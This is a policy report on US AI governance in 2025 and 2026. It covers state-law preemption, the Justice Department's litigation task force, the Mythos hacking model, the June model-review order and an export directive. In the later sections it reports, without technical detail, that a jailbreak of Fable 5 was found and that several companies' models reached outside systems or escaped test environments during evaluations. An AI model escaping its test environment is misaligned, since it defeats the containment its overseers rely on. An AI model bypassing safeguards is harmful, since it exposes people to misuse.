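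Winter-Levy was more positive about the plan's approach to safety. The plan avoided the word "safety" but assigned CAISI to evaluate models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, and it proposed a center where AI companies and the government could share information about incidents. Egan and Salvador had asked for much of this. Winter-Levy questioned whether CAISI could do the work. No statute established it, so a later administration could close it, and the government's staff cuts had often hit recent hires, who tend to be younger and more technically skilled.

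People who worried about advanced AI were often pleased. In *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research group, praised the sections on national security testing, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and incident response, among others. Anthropic welcomed the same emphasis on testing in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, but asked for strict export controls and transparency standards for developers. Both readings are similar in substance to Winter-Levy's. Everyone agreed that the result would depend on what agencies did next, and the main disagreement was about the states.

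### Congress rejects a moratorium, and Trump tries another way

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI models and automated decision systems for ten years. The bill exempted only laws not focused on AI and laws meant to spread the technology (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Senate Republicans softened the ban into a condition on federal funds, and the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

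The opposition was less solid than that vote makes it look. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, argued that the proposal failed because of how its sponsors had drafted it to fit the special rules for budget bills, not because nearly every senator opposed the idea. Ted Cruz, its leading sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, and later pledged to bring it back. In December lawmakers also kept preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, out of the annual defense bill, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025).

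Three weeks after the Senate vote, the Action Plan had proposed a milder version. It recommended that agencies withhold AI-related money from states whose "burdensome" rules would waste it, but not interfere with "prudent laws." It also called for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, to look for state AI rules that hindered its work.

Trump went further on 11 December 2025 with an order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws. *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2025) explains that states with such laws could lose certain federal funds. These included money left over from a federal program to extend broadband.

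### Rubenstein's argument, step by step

David Rubenstein, a constitutional law professor at Washburn University, covered the campaign in three Just Security articles. His argument changed with the proposals because each raised a different legal problem.

Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (May 2025) addressed the House moratorium. Congress can regulate AI companies, and federal rules then override conflicting state ones. But the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government, and the Supreme Court has held that Congress therefore cannot order a state to pass a law or refrain from passing one. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that barred states from legalizing sports betting, because the provision neither regulated private people nor gave them rights, and so could only be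 a command to the states.

The obvious counterexample is the Airline Deregulation Act, which stops states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. The Court treated that law as valid because, within a wider federal scheme, it gave airlines a right to set those things themselves. Rubenstein argued that the AI moratorium had no such scheme behind it and was not even written as a regulation of private conduct, so it resembled the law struck down in *Murphy*. LawAI adds that the airline law left states free to license pilots, zone airports and hold airlines liable for damaged luggage, while the moratorium would have displaced a huge range of state law and "replaced it with nothing".

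This seems a strong argument against the House text and a weaker one against preemption in general. By Rubenstein's account, Congress could meet the test by giving companies an explicit federal right to develop AI. He replied that the rule is "more than a drafting exercise", because it forces Congress to agree on a policy. But a bare right to be left alone would not require much agreement on policy, and it is unclear how a court would treat one.

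The Action Plan moved the dispute from Congress to the president. In Just Security's *The AI Action Plan and Federalism* (July 2025), Rubenstein argued mainly that Congress controls spending, so if it has set aside money for roads or schools, the president cannot add a condition about AI laws without its approval. He thought the Senate vote left no doubt about what Congress wanted. The vote is weaker evidence than he thought, given why the moratorium failed, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because the president needs a law that permits the condition and a failed bill does not provide one.

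Even when Congress approves them, conditions on federal money for states must be clear, related to the program being funded, and not so costly to refuse that they amount to coercion. Rubenstein argued that "burdensome" and "AI-related" were too vague for a state to know what it risked. As an example of an unrelated condition, he described a state losing a federal grant for managing traffic because it regulates AI in hiring. He acknowledged that whether the plan was coercive would depend on how much money the administration withheld.

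Bullock was much less alarmed by the same sentence of the plan. He could find hardly any "AI-related federal funding" that went to states, so the threat seemed small, and he thought it sensible not to waste grants on states whose rules would defeat their purpose. The December order supported Rubenstein's broader reading, since it extended to broadband funding. The administration argued that conflicting AI laws would hold back applications that need fast networks, but that is a weak connection to a program meant to connect homes.

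Bullock and Rubenstein agreed about the FCC, whose power covers telecommunications. Rubenstein saw nothing in its governing statute that lets it regulate AI or override state AI laws. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The major questions doctrine, which critics had also raised against Biden's reporting requirement, makes a broad reading of the FCC's statute even harder to defend.

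On 20 March 2026 the White House released a four-page framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Congress clearly has the power to preempt state law, so Rubenstein's third article, Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, is mostly about whether the proposal would work. Courts already use "undue burden" when a state law interferes with interstate commerce, but they weigh the burden against the law's local benefits. The White House version considered burdens on AI without weighing them against any benefits.

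The framework would have left "generally applicable" laws in force, such as those on fraud and negligence. Rubenstein called this a trap because companies argue in legislatures that such laws are enough, then argue in court that the same laws don't fit AI. He cited lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, in which developers have said that a chatbot is a service, and so not covered by product liability law, and that they owe users no duty of care under negligence law. It is also unclear which laws would count as generally applicable. For example, a rule that employers must audit hiring software for racial bias applies an old principle, but its text singles out AI.

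The framework would also have barred states from regulating AI development or penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Rubenstein found that the only federal duties it offered to place on developers in return were for child safety.

### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption first point to the cost of complying with many laws at once. Rubenstein himself counted nearly 100 measures in 38 states. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, the attorney general's memo of January 2026, quotes Trump's warning of "50 different regulatory regimes" that would be hardest on start-ups. Adam Thierer, who had opposed Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, told Melugin in *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* that AI needs a national framework like the ones the internet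 and personal computing had.

This argument is strongest for training large models. A company trains one model and offers it everywhere, so the strictest large state can in effect set policy for the whole country, including people who cannot vote there. The argument is weaker for local uses such as hiring, renting and medical care, where businesses already deal with different state laws.

Neither point explains why the national standard should contain almost no requirements, and some conservatives objected to that. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* called preemption without federal standards "the worst of both worlds". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), which backed the March proposal, described a consensus that preemption had to come with a national framework.

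A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 came closer to that bargain. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and for three years states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models". Because the draft regulates companies directly, it would largely avoid Rubenstein's *Murphy* objection, but it would still leave unclear where development ends and use begins.

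### What the litigation task force has done

The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026. Commerce's list of onerous laws was due on 11 March. The December order had named only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which became the first target.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April, and the Justice Department moved to join the case about two weeks later. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the department's move as apparently the first federal attempt to void a state AI law since the order. The department did not immediately answer when Axios asked whether the case was part of the process the order set up.

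The department claimed that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause. It argued that the law made companies prevent unintended differences in outcome between races or sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department probably chose this argument because it doesn't depend on the executive order binding states. Colorado had repealed the law by July, but *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that month that a new federal proposal still singled it out. Federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal, but legislators were already trying to amend and delay the law before the department stepped in.

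The administration fared worse in Minnesota. The state had banned AI tools that make fake nude images of people, with only one legislator voting against the ban, and xAI sued in July. On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement arguing that the ban went further than federal law, but the department took no side on whether to suspend it, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban. The passages quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) concern the public interest and xAI's delay in suing, so they reveal little about whether the constitutional claims will succeed.

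In November 2026 the Justice Department announced another AI task force, this one to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The litigation task force, then ten months old, did not appear to have won a court ruling against any state AI law.

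## How did government review of new AI models return in 2026?

While the Justice Department was challenging state AI laws, the administration became more interested in the models themselves. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company decided not to offer it to the public. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, calls the administration's earlier stance "staunchly pro-innovation" and quotes an acquaintance from the national security world as saying, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." Eight weeks after the announcement, Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models early.

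### What Mythos could do

Teddy Nemeroff explained what was new about Mythos in Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* (May 2026). Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. But attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered flaws, and building a working attack takes experts time. Mythos could build one without human help, potentially within minutes or hours, while organizations often take weeks or months to install a patch.

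Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to Mythos to 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organizations, so that they could repair important software first. It supported the program with $100 million in usage credits. Nemeroff thought the approach suited the threat of hacking unusually well, because a model that finds a flaw can also help fix it, but that other dangers might need a different response. Restricting access also only delayed the danger. Chinese companies had repeatedly matched American models within months, and at least one unauthorized group had already got into Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

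Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, was more concerned with who had made the decision. In Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* (April 2026), Rosenblat pointed out that no regulator could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model. California and New York had passed laws requiring developers of frontier models to disclose information, but neither law lets a regulator halt a release. Rosenblat wanted regulators to be able to test a model before its broad release and withhold it if it could cause enough harm. Rosenblat considered the threshold in California's law reasonable (50 deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage), but the law uses it only to require reports.

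Rosenblat argued that this power would leave companies free to train and refine their models. A check at release would do so, but the same article also suggests licensing training runs above a certain size, which would restrict training. A check at release also would not have kept out the unauthorized users, because Anthropic had never broadly released the model they reached.

The government was already in open conflict with Anthropic when Mythos appeared. In February 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was proposing to remove some safeguards under the same law Biden had used to learn about them. The department then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Trump told all federal agencies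 to stop using its technology. On 2 March Tess Bridgeman, a Just Security editor-in-chief, wrote on the site about what the designation did and did not mean. Four days later, Harold Hongju Koh and three co-authors argued on the site that it was pretextual. By May, Nemeroff reported, several agencies were getting around Trump's ban to test Mythos for defensive work. They included CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing center.

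### The order of 2 June

Some officials wanted to go further than testing by agreement. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", as Rosenblat recounted in Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The draft order that reached Trump in May was milder, keeping review voluntary but asking for 90 days of access.

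Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony because he was concerned that the order would slow American companies in their race with China. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that industry had also complained of overregulation. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he signed the new version less than two weeks later. The new version cut the 90 days to 30 and added a clause stating that it created no mandate.

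Much of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with defending computers. It told the Treasury to work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to set up a clearinghouse that would find software flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first. It also told the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Nemeroff had worried about these poorly funded organizations.

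Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to design the system for reviewing new models. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The order doesn't mention CAISI itself, even though the Action Plan had assigned it to test models for cyber risks.

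The system has two parts. The first is a classified set of tests that measure how well a model can hack. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides what level of hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The second is a voluntary framework for models still under development. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will also get early access.

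The order gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", not to the public. For example, if a company in the framework planned to give a model to a group of banks and software firms on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The order sets no date for a public release, which might come later or not at all.

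Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models. Rosenblat wrote that this "slams the door" on an FDA for AI, but the wording only stops agencies from citing section 3 as authority for a licensing system. It does not forbid them to restrict a model under another law, and a standard clause in section 5 preserves their existing legal powers.

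### How it compares with Biden's reporting duty

Both orders try to give the government early knowledge of dangerous models, but they go about it very differently.

| | Reporting duty of 2023 | Review under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Trigger | Amount of computation used in training, by default more than 10^26 operations | Hacking ability, measured by classified tests |
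| What the government receives | Information on training plans, security and test results | Access to the model itself for up to 30 days |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | No specific statute |

The new trigger is closer to the actual danger than the 2023 threshold, which a small model that hacks well could escape and a huge one that hacks badly would meet. But a company could work out whether the 2023 order covered it, while under the 2026 order it has to ask the government, because the tests are secret. The 2026 trigger is also based only on hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at attacking software.

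Access to a model may be more useful than a company's report, because officials can run tests that the company did not think of or did not want to run. But a company can decline to provide it. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) stressed that the order doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models.

Trump's order is on firmer legal ground than Biden's only because it requires nothing of developers, so the argument over the Defense Production Act does not arise. Besides that act, Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for two related provisions, sections 4.2(c) and (d). His message to Congress, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, cites the emergency powers law.

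Justin Hendrix argued in Just Security in June 2026 that Trump had discarded a reporting requirement designed to reveal the kind of risk Mythos posed. This is partly right, but Anthropic announced Mythos's abilities itself, so a report would mainly have given officials earlier notice. The requirement would have mattered more with a developer that preferred not to disclose its model's abilities.

### Two readings of the June order

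In June, Rosenblat argued that the administration had built most of what a workable system needs but declined to make it binding. Rosenblat wrote that experts disagree about how to measure whether a model could help build a bioweapon or encourage self-harm, but that hacking is easier to test because either the flaw exists and the model exploits it, or not. A regulator can therefore base a threshold on hacking. Rosenblat concluded that the remaining obstacle was political, and that a voluntary system cannot deal with a developer that is reckless, is controlled by a foreign adversary, or changes its mind.

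The order's text supports much of this. Section 3 creates a capability test and a body to set the threshold, and participation is voluntary for developers. But Rosenblat overstates how close the technical problem is to being solved. A test can show that a model broke into a particular system, but someone still has to decide how many break-ins make a model dangerous, given how well defended the targets were and how much humans helped. The order leaves that judgment to the NSA, and outside researchers cannot check a classified answer. The president also can't make the political choice alone, because compulsory review needs a statute.

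In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), law professor J. Benton Heath argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without pointing to an existing law or getting a new one. On this view, the president did not have the power that section 3(c) disclaimed.

Heath mainly argued that the order continues Trump's usual way of governing, which Heath called the "Chokepoint State". The government controls access to things that others need, such as money, visas or advanced chips, and uses that control to reward allies and punish opponents. The order could do the same with AI. The NSA selects a model by a secret process, and the government and the developer choose who else may use it. The order gives no criteria for choosing these partners and no limit on how long their privileged access lasts. Heath wrote that large companies would accept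 this because it protects their position and lends them the authority of the state. As evidence, Heath cited the law firm A&O Shearman, which was already urging companies to approach agencies to become trusted partners.

Heath is right about the gaps, since the order never defines "trusted partner". Heath's argument also fits what Nemeroff describes from before the order, when the administration was reportedly resisting Anthropic's plan to add 70 organizations to Glasswing. But the NSA's label has no legal force under the order, so a developer whose model gets the label can still release it to everyone the next day. Keeping a model within a private circle indefinitely would require the developer's consent, as Heath acknowledges, and most developers make their money by selling models widely. The instruction to help hospitals, small banks and utilities get access also points away from a closed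 circle, though it is only to "facilitate" that access.

The two writers disagreed most about the remedy. Rosenblat wanted to make the review mandatory, while Heath thought that would lock in the advantages of the largest firms. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) also raised Heath's concern about concentrated power, and added that controlling models may draw money and attention away from fixing the old, insecure systems that make attacks so damaging.

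The order leaves room for government overreach, which gives people who favor light regulation a different reason to distrust it. The NSA can secretly set the threshold as low as it likes. Companies that sell to government agencies may not feel free to refuse those agencies' requests. And since section 3(c) limits only section 3, officials who are unhappy with a company's answer can use another power, as they did ten days after Trump signed the order.

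### The restriction on Anthropic's models

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive covering two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Hendrix described in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The directive required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic then turned both models off for all customers, presumably because it could not reliably distinguish Americans from everyone else.

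Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic replied that the risk was no different from the risk of models already on the market, and that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

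American export controls restrict goods leaving the country, but they can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. That did not settle whether they could support an order this broad, and on 15 June Just Security published an article by Brian Egan on the legal considerations. The directive was a poor fit for the stated danger because a jailbreak works just as well for an American as for a foreigner. If Anthropic had been able to apply the nationality restriction as written, the flaw would have remained open to every American user.

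Hendrix saw the episode as evidence that the government was improvising. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the directive "baffling" because the same administration had loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China. A week earlier, a presidential memorandum on national security had said that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Commerce then made Anthropic cut off allied governments, some of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Adam Thierer, a critic of Biden's reporting duty, accepted that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls but called the directive "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI".

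The directive did not use the June framework, which the agencies had not yet had time to design. Sharing a model early is still voluntary, but after the directive, a developer that declines knows Commerce may be able to take the model off the market later. This supports Heath's argument that the administration prefers discretion to rules. It complicates Rosenblat's claim that the government cannot bind an unwilling company, although the power the government used was crude and came late.

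The restriction apparently did not last long. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a test of Mythos 5 in July, so at least one foreign government body was using the model by then. On 9 November Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5 for general use.

### September's accord and the case for independent testing

Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Trump's answer was an agreement with the companies. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

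- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards. This includes preventing them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

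Under the accord, the auditor reports to the company's board, not to the Commerce Department. The accord creates no legal requirements, though it states that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them.

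The accord includes outside evaluation but gives the government no way to punish a company that skips it. At least two of the six companies had shown interest in something stronger. Two days before the June directive, Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. An OpenAI executive had told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations.

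Trump also signed an executive order that day, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It mainly tells agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. An agency applying OMB's rules on high-impact AI would therefore still use the old definition.

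As of late November, no title in Just Security's AI archive mentioned the September order. The site's contributors were writing about independent oversight instead. On 15 September, two weeks before the companies promised outside audits, Suzanne Nossel published an article on what such oversight "must get right". On 28 September Josh Richards and Gabe Arrington argued for independent oversight, citing the models' escapes from test environments. On 22 October Evelyn Aswad raised "some inconvenient questions" (a phrase from her article's title) about independent evaluations.
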